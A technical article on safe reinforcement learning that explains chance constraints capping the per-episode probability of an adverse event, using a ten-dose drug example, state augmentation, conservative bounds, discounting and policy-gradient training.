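# Bounding the probability of an adverse event per episode in safe reinforcement learning

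## Episodes, adverse events and the ways to limit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a sequence of decisions. A program tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its choices to maximize its total numerical reward. Researchers have used it for games, robots and data-centre cooling. Some also study it for medical treatment, where a doctor picks a dose, sees how the patient responds and then picks the next. Maximizing reward is not enough there, because the dosing strategy that works best on average may still injure some patients. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. One such limit caps the probability that an episode, such as one patient's course of treatment, contains an adverse event.

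A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) object that this leaves the probability of harm unknown. They give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The reward is the plant's yield, so to set a penalty someone must express the harm of an explosion, perhaps including deaths, in units of yield. With a limit, the designer specifies an acceptable probability of harm, and training searches for the policy with the highest reward that stays within it.

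### A course of ten doses

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for any current state and action. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that, given the current state, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next one. In reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are unknown, so the program has to work from samples.

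Suppose a patient receives ten daily doses of a drug, and each morning the clinic chooses between a standard and a high dose. The state is the day number and whatever the clinic has measured, and the action is the dose. The high dose works better, so it earns more reward, but it carries a 1% chance of an adverse event, say a serious bleed, compared with 0.2% for the standard dose. These percentages are invented. Adverse events are independent from day to day, and the course runs to the tenth dose whatever happens.

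An episode is one patient's complete run of $H = 10$ decisions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A policy is a rule that maps what the clinic knows each morning to a dose.

A patient gets through ten standard doses without an adverse event with probability $0.998^{10}$, about 0.980, so the probability of at least one event in the episode is 2.0%. For ten high doses it is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. Suppose the clinic tolerates an adverse event in at most a fraction $\delta = 5\%$ of episodes, which allows ten standard doses but not ten high ones. Three high doses and seven standard ones give a probability of 4.3%, and replacing another standard dose with a high one raises it to 5.1%. The clinic can get closer to the limit by giving the fourth high dose to a randomly chosen 88% of patients, which keeps the probability over all patients just below 5%. This is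 one reason the definition of a policy allows randomness.

### Four kinds of limit

A cap on the probability per episode is one way to write a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations and how they relate. Four kinds of limit are enough for the dosing problem. In the table, $c_t$ is a safety cost the designer assigns to decision $t$.

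| Limit on | Requirement | Plans it admits in the ten-dose example |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$ | Depends on the costs and on $d$ |
| Event probability at each step | $\mathbb{P}(\text{event at } t) \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$ | All of them if $\varepsilon$ is 1%; only ten standard doses if it is 0.5% |
| Event probability per episode | $\mathbb{P}(\text{event at some } t) \le \delta$ | Up to three high doses if $\delta$ is 5% |
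| Every possible trajectory | $\mathbb{P}(\text{event at some } t) = 0$ | None |

The expected-cost constraint, which limits the average cost per episode, is among the most popular in the field, largely because a cost that adds up over time fits the same mathematics as a reward. It does not restrict how the cost is spread over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average, so an expected-cost constraint cannot distinguish between the two. Yet if a cost of 10 stands for ten days of nausea and a cost of 100 for organ failure, the first policy causes organ failure in one patient out of ten and the second never does. Chen, Subramanian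 and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a policy can also satisfy the constraint while causing harm in every trajectory, as long as the total amount stays below the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming ran policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. These figures are weaker evidence against relying on averages than they appear, because the mean cost also exceeded 25 in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. In the remaining combination, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also did little of its task, with a return of 2.9, while three of its competitors reached about 25.

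Considering the variance of the return alongside its average does not help much either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

A limit on the probability of an event at each step controls the event itself and is comparatively easy to handle, but small risks accumulate over an episode. With a daily limit of 1%, the clinic may give the high dose on all ten days, and 9.6% of its patients will have an event if the daily risks are independent. Without independence, a daily probability of exactly 1% can produce an event in as few as 1% of episodes, if the same patient in every hundred reacts each day, or as many as 10%, if no patient reacts twice. The daily probability alone therefore determines the probability per episode only to within a factor of ten.

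The clinic could choose a daily limit strict enough to keep the risk over the whole course within 5%. That limit would be about 0.5%, which rules out the high dose even though three high doses fit within the tolerance. For a course of a hundred decisions, the daily limit falls to about 0.05%. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) makes the general point for control engineering that, as the number of steps grows, the required probability of safety at each step approaches one so quickly that the limit effectively forbids any risk. The paper traces the problem to the fact that limits per step ignore how events at different times are related.

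The limit per episode avoids this accumulation because it bounds the probability of at least one adverse event anywhere in the trajectory. It is a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of a stated event be at most $\delta$. Control engineers also call it a joint or mission-wide chance constraint. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) argues that it is the more meaningful requirement for some tasks, since what matters on a drive is whether the car collides at all. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They cite a cap on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode as a requirement in robotics. They add that this cap is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, although such a limit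 can imply the cap if the cost is chosen suitably.

A limit per episode has gaps of its own. It counts a patient with one bleed the same as a patient with four. It bounds the average risk at 5%, but not the risk to any one patient. And once a trajectory contains an adverse event, further events in it don't count against the limit, so a controller whose risk is below the limit may gain by causing an event. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports controllers that do this to reduce their running cost, the quantity they are built to minimise. In four simulated environments, the standard formulation produced unsafe trajectories with an average cost between 0.7 and 1.0, compared with 9.2 to 16.4 for safe ones. The paper's remedy is to optimise performance over the safe trajectories only. With the same planning method, this raised the average cost of unsafe trajectories to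 between 4.1 and 6.9, which removed most of their advantage.

The strictest requirement is that no possible trajectory contain the event. Chen and colleagues consider this ideal but too ambitious, so they require it only with high probability. No plan in the dosing example meets it, since even the standard dose carries a 0.2% risk, and a clinic that insisted on zero would have to stop treating patients. Wachi and colleagues note a milder consequence, that requirements which must hold with probability one usually reduce reward. Such requirements make more sense for quantities that the policy itself sets, because a clinic can guarantee that it will never exceed a maximum dose but not how a patient's body will respond. A treatment example in Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, accordingly combines a hard cap on each dose with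 an upper bound $\delta$ on the probability of death.

### Adverse events, constraint violations and two small probabilities

An adverse event happens to a patient, while a constraint violation is the use of a policy whose event probability exceeds $\delta$. Either can occur without the other. Under the plan with three high doses, about four patients in a hundred have an adverse event, but the clinic still satisfies the constraint. If the clinic gives everyone ten high doses, it violates the constraint from the first patient on, but there is a 13% chance that none of the first twenty patients has an event. Many papers use "violation" for the event itself. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), for example, calls $\delta$ the allowed violation probability.

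The clinic does not know the true event rates and has to estimate them from data. The confidence error, $\zeta$, is the probability that the data are unrepresentative enough to make a stated guarantee false. In their main theorem, Lu and Yi prove that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the sampled data, their algorithm returns a policy whose event probability is at most $\delta$, where the event is a total cost above a budget. If many clinics each gathered their own data and ran such a procedure with $\zeta$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, on average at most one in a hundred would get a policy that breaks the limit, probably without noticing. The others would still see adverse events in up to 5% of their episodes. More data can reduce $\zeta$ but not $\delta$, which is a choice. For a new patient, averaged over the randomness in both the data and the treatment, the guarantee caps the probability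 of an event at $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, just under 6%.

Readers can't tell the two apart by their symbols. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses $\delta$ for the probability that its confidence bounds fail to contain the system's true dynamics, and it limits an expected cost. A $\delta$ of 5% in its theorems is therefore a confidence error and does not mean that 5% of episodes may go wrong.

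### Origins

Constraints that may fail with a stated probability come from operations research. Charnes and Cooper introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty. Their follow-up, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), looked for conditions under which such a problem has a deterministic equivalent. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) then restricted the joint probability of several random conditions, a direct precursor of limits on a whole episode.

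Research on sequential decisions with cost limits has a separate origin. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the constrained Markov decision process to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary model, and the goal is to maximise reward while keeping each expected total cost within its limit. Altman also showed that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because a mixture of actions can bring the expected cost exactly to the limit when every fixed choice would put it above or below.

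Geibel and Wysotzki combined the two lines of work in reinforcement learning. They define a set of error states, which end the episode, and measure a policy's risk from a given starting state as the probability that its trajectory reaches one of them. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping this risk below a threshold chosen by the user. They tested the method on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the tank's level and concentrations had to stay within set intervals. They also showed that the risk equals the expected total of a suitably defined cost, so it fits into a constrained Markov decision process.

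## Writing the probability of an adverse event as an expected cost

Methods for constrained Markov decision processes keep the average of some cost below a limit, whereas a chance constraint limits a probability. The indicator cost connects the two. It is 1 if the trajectory contains an adverse event and 0 if it does not. Write $A$ for the event that at least one adverse event occurs, and $\mathbb{1}_A$ for its indicator. An average is the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, so

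$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}_A] = 1 \cdot \mathbb{P}(A) + 0 \cdot (1 - \mathbb{P}(A)) = \mathbb{P}(A).$$

If 43 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, the total cost is 43 and the average is 0.043, which is also the fraction of patients who bled. Therefore, requiring $\mathbb{P}(A) \le \delta$ is the same as requiring an average indicator cost of at most $\delta$. This holds exactly for every policy, no matter how the risks on different days depend on each other.

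This doesn't yet give a constrained Markov decision process, in which the cost of an episode is a sum of per-step costs that each depend only on the current state and action. The indicator depends on the whole trajectory. Chen and colleagues write its complement, the indicator of a safe trajectory, as a product with one factor per step, which equals 1 only if every step is safe, and use the product to derive gradient estimators for training. Mestres and colleagues put the indicator of the full trajectory directly into their constraint. That is enough for a method that learns from complete sampled episodes, but a method that works through an episode one decision at a time needs a sum of per-step costs.

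### A flag for the first event

Let $e_t$ be 1 if an adverse event follows decision $t$ and 0 otherwise. If each day's cost were $e_t$, a patient with four bleeds would have a total cost of 4. Only the first bleed should add to the cost, but the ordinary state does not show whether today's bleed is the first. Two patients may have identical measurements on the sixth morning even though one of them bled on the second day.

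The remedy is to add a flag $f_t$ to the state. It starts at 0, switches to 1 at the first event and stays there:

$$f_{t+1} = \max(f_t, e_t), \qquad c_t = (1 - f_t)\, e_t.$$

The charge $c_t$ is 1 on the day of the first event and 0 on every other day. Over the episode the charges add up to 1 if there was an event and to 0 if there was none, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] = \mathbb{P}(A).$$

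The chance constraint is now an ordinary expected-cost constraint with limit $\delta$, on a state augmented with the flag. The reformulation is exact and only doubles the number of states.

The new form allows dynamic programming, which computes a quantity backwards from the last decision. In the ten-dose example, let $q_t$ be the probability of an event from day $t$ onward for a patient whose flag is still 0, and let $p_t$ be the risk of that day's dose. The patient either has the event today or survives the day and faces the remaining risk:

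$$q_t = p_t + (1 - p_t)\, q_{t+1}, \qquad q_{11} = 0.$$

Working backward from day 10, the plan with high doses on the first three days has a remaining risk of 0.2% on day 10 and 1.39% on day 4. The high doses raise it to 2.38% on day 3, 3.35% on day 2 and 4.32% on day 1, which matches the 4.3% found earlier by multiplying the daily chances of no event.

Geibel and Wysotzki's cost, whose expected total equals the risk, is a version of this construction for episodes that end at the first event. They add one extra state that a trajectory enters after an error state and never leaves. The move from an error state into the extra state has a cost of 1, and every other move has a cost of 0. Because the cost is assigned to leaving the error state, an episode that begins in one also has a total cost of 1. The flag is needed when episodes continue after the event, as a course of treatment usually does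 after a bleed.

Control engineers use the same device to make dynamic programming applicable. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) explains that standard dynamic programming does not apply to joint chance constraints, because they tie together what happens at different times. It applies again once the state includes a binary record of whether the trajectory has been safe so far. The paper also shows that an optimal policy can be a mixture of two deterministic policies whose actions depend on this record. The clinic's policy of giving the fourth high dose to 88% of patients is a similar mixture, although it ignores the record. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) updates the record by multiplying it by the indicator that the next state is safe, so once the record becomes zero it stays zero. For tasks that must also reach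 a target, the paper uses a variable with three values.

A policy that can read the flag can also treat patients differently after a first event.

The flag records only the past, so the rest of the state must still contain whatever predicts the next event. Geibel and Wysotzki found that this information was missing in their feed tank problem when they wanted a fixed schedule of outflows that did not respond to measurements. The state was only the time step, but the chance of an error also depended on earlier outflows, so the Markov property failed for the risk. They fixed this by adding all past actions to the state. A clinic would have the same problem if the drug accumulated in the body and the clinic's records showed only the day number.

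### A budget for accumulated cost

Some adverse events depend on accumulated harm. The clinic may accept two days of nausea in a course but want at most 5% of patients to have more than two. With a cost of 1 for each day of nausea, the event is "total cost exceeds $d$", where $d = 2$. The indicator identity still applies, but the state must now include the number of days of nausea so far, not just a flag. On the last morning, a patient who has had two days of nausea can still exceed the limit, but a patient who has had none cannot. If the state omits the count, both patients are assigned the same remaining risk, which is wrong for at least one of them.

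An average cost does not have this problem, because the expected future cost does not depend on what a patient has already accumulated. Kim and Jang (2026) illustrate the difference in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* with two strategies, each of which has two stages and treats a patient with probability one half at each stage, at a cost of 1 per treatment. In the first strategy, a single coin toss decides whether the patient is treated at both stages or at neither. In the second, a new coin is tossed at each stage. Both strategies have an average total cost of 1 and the same cost distribution at each stage. With a budget between 1 and 2, the total exceeds the budget in half of all cases under the first strategy and in a quarter under the second. Over ten stages, with a budget just short of ten treatments, the probabilities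 are one half and one in 1,024. As with the daily bleeding risks earlier, separate estimates for each stage cannot give the probability for the whole course.

What does work is to carry the remaining budget in the state. It starts at $b_1 = d$, and each charge reduces it, so the event occurs when it falls below zero. Lu and Yi prove that the current state, the remaining budget and the time together determine the probability of an overrun for a policy that bases its actions on them. In the present notation, their recursion is

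$$q_t(s, b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q_{t+1}\big(s',\, b - c(s, a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$ with budget $b$, $c(s,a)$ is its cost, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. After the last decision $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi build their certificates for learned policies on this recursion. To return to an expected cost, the designer charges 1 at the step where the budget first turns negative. The flag is the special case in which every event costs 1 and $d$ is zero, so that the first event exhausts the budget.

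Tracking the budget increases the number of states. If costs are whole numbers and $d$ is 25, the budget has 27 distinguishable values, which are 0 to 25 and one for "overrun". Two such budgets multiply the number of states by 729. Fractional costs also require a grid. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every cost up, so every real overrun is still an overrun after rounding. But rounding can also produce overruns that do not really happen. On a grid of whole numbers, ten costs of 0.1 count as 10 instead of 1. Lu and Yi note that a policy whose total often ends just below $d$ may satisfy the true constraint but violate the rounded one, even when the transition probabilities are known.

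Kim and Jang avoid the augmented state. They work from records of past treatment and have no transition model for a recursion, so they compare a finite list of complete strategies by estimating the whole distribution of total cost for each. They can choose only from that list.

### Charging every unsafe step

Much of the literature uses neither a flag nor a budget. Wachi and colleagues find that most earlier work on joint chance constraints relies on approximations or extra assumptions because the original problem is hard to solve directly. The most common approximation charges 1 for every unsafe step. Let $N = \sum_t e_t$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound:

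$$\mathbb{P}(A) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{P}(e_t = 1) = \mathbb{E}[N].$$

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most $\delta$, the probability of the event is also at most $\delta$. This constraint doesn't need a flag recording whether the event has already happened, because the cost at each step depends only on that step.

How much this costs depends on repetition. The average number of unsafe steps equals the probability of at least one, multiplied by the average number in the trajectories that have any:

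$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{P}(A) \cdot \mathbb{E}[N \mid A].$$

The last factor is the sum divided by the true probability, which shows how many times too strict the substitute is. In the ten-dose example, a second bleed is rare. Three high doses and seven standard ones give a sum of 4.4% and a true probability of 4.3%, so the factor is 1.02. Suppose instead that the harm is a spell of low blood pressure, the monitor checks every hour, and each spell lasts ten hours. Each spell then adds 10 to the sum, so a limit of 5% on the sum permits spells in only 0.5% of episodes. If the monitor checks every six minutes, the same limit permits spells in only 0.05% of episodes, even though the patients are the same.

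Chen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that every policy satisfying this substitute condition also satisfies the chance constraint. They require the average fraction of safe steps to be at least $1 - \delta/H$, where $H$ is the number of checked states in an episode. Multiplying by $H$ gives the condition above, $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. The converse is false, since a policy can satisfy the chance constraint without satisfying this condition. Mestres and colleagues give a version of the same result and credit the original to a 2023 paper led by Paternain, one of Chen's co-authors.

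A stricter limit admits fewer policies and may therefore sacrifice return, which is the total reward of an episode. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues bounds the sacrifice. Let $R_{\text{prob}}$ be the best average return under the chance constraint and $R_{\text{sum}}$ the best under the summed one. Then

$$R_{\text{sum}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\, \delta\, \frac{H-1}{H}.$$

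Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the summed constraint, which is roughly the extra return gained per unit increase in the limit on the average fraction of unsafe steps. The left inequality follows from Proposition 1. For the right inequality, an episode that contains an event has at most $H$ unsafe steps, so a policy with event probability $\delta$ has at most a fraction $\delta$ of its steps unsafe on average. The best policy under the chance constraint therefore also satisfies a looser summed constraint, with limit $\delta$ instead of $\delta/H$. The two limits differ by $\delta(H-1)/H$. Relaxing a limit brings diminishing gains, so the extra return is at most $\lambda$ times that difference. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. Large neural networks come close to this, and for them the bound holds with an added error.

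Chen and colleagues note that the gap vanishes at $\delta = 0$, where both constraints forbid every event, but caution that $\lambda$ itself changes with $\delta$. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose each high dose in the ten-dose example earns one unit more than a standard dose. Among policies that ignore past events, the summed constraint allows an average of 3.75 high doses per patient and the exact one about 3.9, so the true loss is about 0.15 units. Each further high dose adds 0.8 percentage points to the expected number of events, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 1,250. Theorem 1 then caps the loss at $1{,}250 \times 0.05 \times 0.9$, or about 56 units, although ten high doses would earn only ten units more than ten standard doses.

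They also compared the two formulations in simulation, first in a navigation task with five obstacles, where they trained policies with many weights on safety. At equal safety, the policies trained on the probability reached a higher return overall. They then used three standard tasks: Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, and two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark. The table gives their averages. The last row uses the better of their two training methods.

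| Limit used in training | Lunar Lander: safe episodes | PointGoal1: return, safety | CarGoal1: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 14.8, 80.6% | 17.7, 79.9% |
| Cumulative cost | 89.0% | 5.6, 89.4% | 7.9, 89.4% |
| Event probability | 95.3% | 6.8, 94.3% | 14.6, 99.1% |

Chen and colleagues use Theorem 1 to explain the Safety Gym results, but it explains only part of the pattern. The theorem implies that the summed constraint lowers return, but it does not explain why the policies trained on cumulative cost were also less safe. Any policy that met the summed constraint at $\delta = 5\%$ would be safe in at least 95% of landings, so a figure of 89.0% means that training did not meet the constraint or that the limit used was looser. In the Safety Gym tasks, the two rows also come from different learning algorithms, so they differ in more than the formulation. On PointGoal1,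 the difference in return is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 in each row.

It is also unclear whether the Safety Gym percentages are shares of safe episodes. Chen and colleagues evaluated ten policies five times each. If each evaluation was one episode, the share of safe episodes would have to be a multiple of 2%, which 80.6% and 94.3% are not. The figures may be shares of safe steps, which are a poor guide to the probability per episode. The Lunar Lander result, with 200 evaluations for each of ten runs, is better evidence that training on the event probability works, but it doesn't show how much return would be lost if training actually satisfied the summed constraint.

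### Markov's inequality

For the event "total cost exceeds $d$", a designer can avoid the budget in the state by limiting the average total cost more strictly. Let $C$ be the total cost, which cannot be negative. Whenever $C$ exceeds $d$, it contributes more than $d$ to the average, so

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

Markov's inequality guarantees that an episode's cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\delta$ if the average cost is at most $\delta d$. With $d = 25$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the average may not exceed 1.25. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode never exceeds $d$, but its average cost is eight times this limit. The inequality is nearly exact only when an episode costs either nothing or just over $d$. It uses only the mean of the cost distribution. The union bound is the same inequality applied to the number of unsafe steps, with a threshold of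 one.

Both substitutes are conservative. A trained policy that meets the substitute limit also keeps the probability of an adverse event within the tolerance, though it may treat patients less effectively than the tolerance would allow.

### Discounting

The third substitute, discounted cost, can err in the other direction by understating the risk. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward or cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This keeps totals finite in tasks that never end, but it also makes late adverse events count less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an event at step 100 counts as $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A policy whose adverse events all occur at step 100 could therefore harm 13.7% of patients and still have a discounted risk of 5%. A policy trained under a limit on discounted risk can meet that limit by postponing harm.

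Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They use it anyway because their algorithm learns from a weighted sum of return and risk, and learning may oscillate without converging if only the return is discounted. Discounting both equally guarantees convergence for a finite problem and a fixed weight. They therefore learn with the discounted risk but use the undiscounted risk to decide whether the policy has become too dangerous. On a grid of 36 squares with a risk threshold of 13%, this gave the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk. This method requires a second risk estimate for every state, which they consider a minor burden.

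Mestres and colleagues work out how much protection remains when a designer combines discounting with the union bound. Their cost charges 1 for an unsafe step and subtracts an allowance of $\delta/H$ at every step, and the discounted total must not be positive on average. They prove that the event probability is then at most $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{-k}.$$

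Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the guarantee is exact. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 5.2% for ten decisions and 8.6% for a hundred. For a thousand it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by $\kappa$ restores the 5% guarantee but is practical only for short episodes. With a thousand decisions, a policy whose risk is spread evenly over time would have to keep its event probability near 0.002%.

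Mestres and colleagues nevertheless discount in their robot experiments, because discounting gave better results when combined with a smoothed cost that rises as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a stricter constraint, which must hold over the next $T$ steps from every safe state. A limit on the discounted sum of unsafe steps implies this constraint if the discount factor is large enough and $T$ is small enough. The theorem shows only that suitable values exist, so a designer cannot use it to check a particular choice. For a course with a fixed number of doses, the total cost is finite even without discounting, so the simplest solution is not to discount the safety cost.

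### What the indicator leaves out

Even an exact constraint on the indicator ignores severity. A nosebleed and a fatal haemorrhage have the same cost if both meet the definition of an adverse event. With accumulated costs, a small overrun of the budget counts the same as a tenfold one. Kim and Jang contrast this with a limit on the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst fraction $\delta$ of episodes. Keeping that average below $d$ also keeps the probability of an overrun below $\delta$, and it excludes strategies that overrun rarely but by a wide margin. The limit is therefore another conservative substitute, but it accounts for severity. A clinic could also define several events and give each its own tolerance, say 5% for any bleed and 0.1% for a fatal one. Lu and Yi's formulation permits this because it has a separate budget for each constraint.

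The indicator also does not count events after the first. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this in the tank problem because later violations "do not make things worse with respect to the chance constraints". A clinic that cares about second bleeds needs another cost alongside the indicator, such as the average number of bleeds.

Finally, a program can only add up recorded events. If the clinic misses one affected patient in five, at random, a recorded rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.25%. A known detection rate would allow this correction, but correcting is harder when the policy influences detection. If the actions include ordering blood tests, fewer tests mean fewer recorded bleeds, and training to a limit on recorded events will favor policies that test less. Bleeds after the episode ends are also left out. In a ten-day course, a bleed two days after the tenth dose does not count,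 even if that dose caused it.

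## Training a policy to keep the probability below the limit

To find a policy that meets the exact constraint, the methods below describe the policy by adjustable numbers $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. They run episodes, estimate how small changes in $\theta$ would affect return and the probability of an adverse event, and move $\theta$ slightly in a favorable direction. Researchers have had a formula for the effect on return since the 1990s. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave what they believed to be the first explicit formula for the effect on the probability. Earlier work had replaced the probability with a bound or used an approximate gradient.

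### The gradient of the event probability

A gradient collects the rates at which a quantity changes with each number in $\theta$. The derivation starts from the probability of a single trajectory $\tau$. The first state has probability $\mu(s_1)$, and each decision contributes the probability of the action and the probability of the next state:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

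The event probability is the total probability of all trajectories that contain an event, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}_A(\tau)$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and its gradient equals $p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for $\mu$ and $P$ drop out because they don't contain $\theta$. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{P}(A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}_A \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

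Each term in the sum, which statisticians call a score, is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the chosen action more likely. The formula, a likelihood-ratio gradient, doesn't require the transition probabilities. We only need to run episodes, note which ones contain an event, and know the policy's action probabilities. The 2022 paper proves the equivalent result for the probability of a safe trajectory by unrolling the episode one decision at a time. Because scores average to zero, the gradient of that probability differs from the gradient of the event probability only in sign.

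In the ten-dose example, suppose the clinic gives the high dose with the same probability $p$ every morning and adjusts $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The score is $1-p$ for a high dose and $-p$ for a standard one, so an episode's scores sum to its number of high doses minus the expected number, $10p$. At $p = 0.5$, 5.8% of patients have an event. Those patients receive 5.32 high doses on average, compared with 5 for all patients. The gradient is therefore $0.058 \times 0.32$, or about 0.019. It is positive, so making high doses more likely increases the risk.

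### Estimating it from episodes

Chen and colleagues call the simplest estimator SPG-REINFORCE, after "safe policy gradient" and the 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. It runs one episode, adds up the scores, and multiplies the sum by 1 if the whole trajectory was safe and by 0 otherwise. Every action gets credit for the whole episode, because one early unsafe step makes the entire trajectory unsafe, whereas the usual gradient for return credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. Since unsafe episodes are multiplied by 0, they contribute nothing to the safety gradient, which slows learning when the initial policy is almost always unsafe.

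When events are rare, this estimator has high variance because nearly every episode contributes its full sum of scores, which is mostly noise. In the dosing example at $p = 0.5$, it takes about 26,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient. Multiplying each episode's sum of scores by the event indicator instead, and reversing the sign, gives the same average with a sixteenth of the variance, so about 1,600 episodes are enough.

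Even with the better estimator, a batch of episodes with no events provides no evidence that any action is riskier than another. At an event probability of 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no events with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. At 0.1%, that probability rises to 90%. Estimating the event probability with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 9,900 episodes at 1% and 99,900 at 0.1%. Clinics generally cannot supply that many episodes, though simulators can.

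One way to get more from each episode is to replace the outcome of its remaining steps with their probability of being safe. SPG-Actor-Critic multiplies the score of decision $t$ by

$$\mathbb{1}\{\text{safe up to } t\} \cdot \mathbb{P}(\text{safe after } t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The second factor comes from a critic, a separate function that the program fits to past episodes. If the critic is correct, the average gradient stays the same, but a bleed on the tenth day no longer erases what the first nine doses contribute. Chen and colleagues prove that this averaging reduces the variance of the weights. Their proof leaves out the scores that the weights multiply, so they describe the same claim about the gradient's variance as an intuition. The critic must depend on the action as well as the state, because scores average to zero within each state and a critic that used only the state would add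 nothing to the gradient on average. An inaccurate critic biases the gradient, a problem that SPG-REINFORCE does not have.

In the task used to compare the estimators, a point had to cross a square with five obstacles and reach a goal within 20 steps, with $\delta = 5\%$. The critic was a two-parameter curve that converted the distance to the nearest obstacle into a probability. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, both estimators brought the time-averaged event rate close to 5% and the return to about −2 per step. SPG-Actor-Critic approached the limit faster and with less variation between runs.

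In the Lunar Lander task, SPG-REINFORCE averaged a 6.7% event rate over ten runs, above the 5% limit, and SPG-Actor-Critic averaged 4.7%. SPG-Actor-Critic also kept its return close to that of the unconstrained policies, while SPG-REINFORCE had about the same return as the cumulative-cost policies.

### The primal-dual loop

The gradients show how to raise return or lower risk, but training also needs an exchange rate between them. The Lagrangian supplies one:

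$$L(\theta, \lambda) = V(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{P}(A) - \delta\big).$$

Here $V$ is the average return and the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on risk. The right price is unknown beforehand, so Chen and colleagues adjust it during training:

1. Run an episode with the current policy and record whether it contains an event.
2. Move $\theta$ along the estimated gradient of $L$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\mathbb{1}_A - \delta)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
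4. Repeat.

With $\delta = 5\%$, an event raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and an event-free episode lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so one event offsets nineteen episodes without one. $\lambda$ tends to rise when events occur in more than 5% of episodes, which pushes the policy towards caution, and tends to fall when they occur in fewer. This feedback is erratic when events are rare. If the limit were 0.5%, an event probability of 1% would be twice the limit, but 37% of batches of 100 episodes would contain no events and so would lower $\lambda$.

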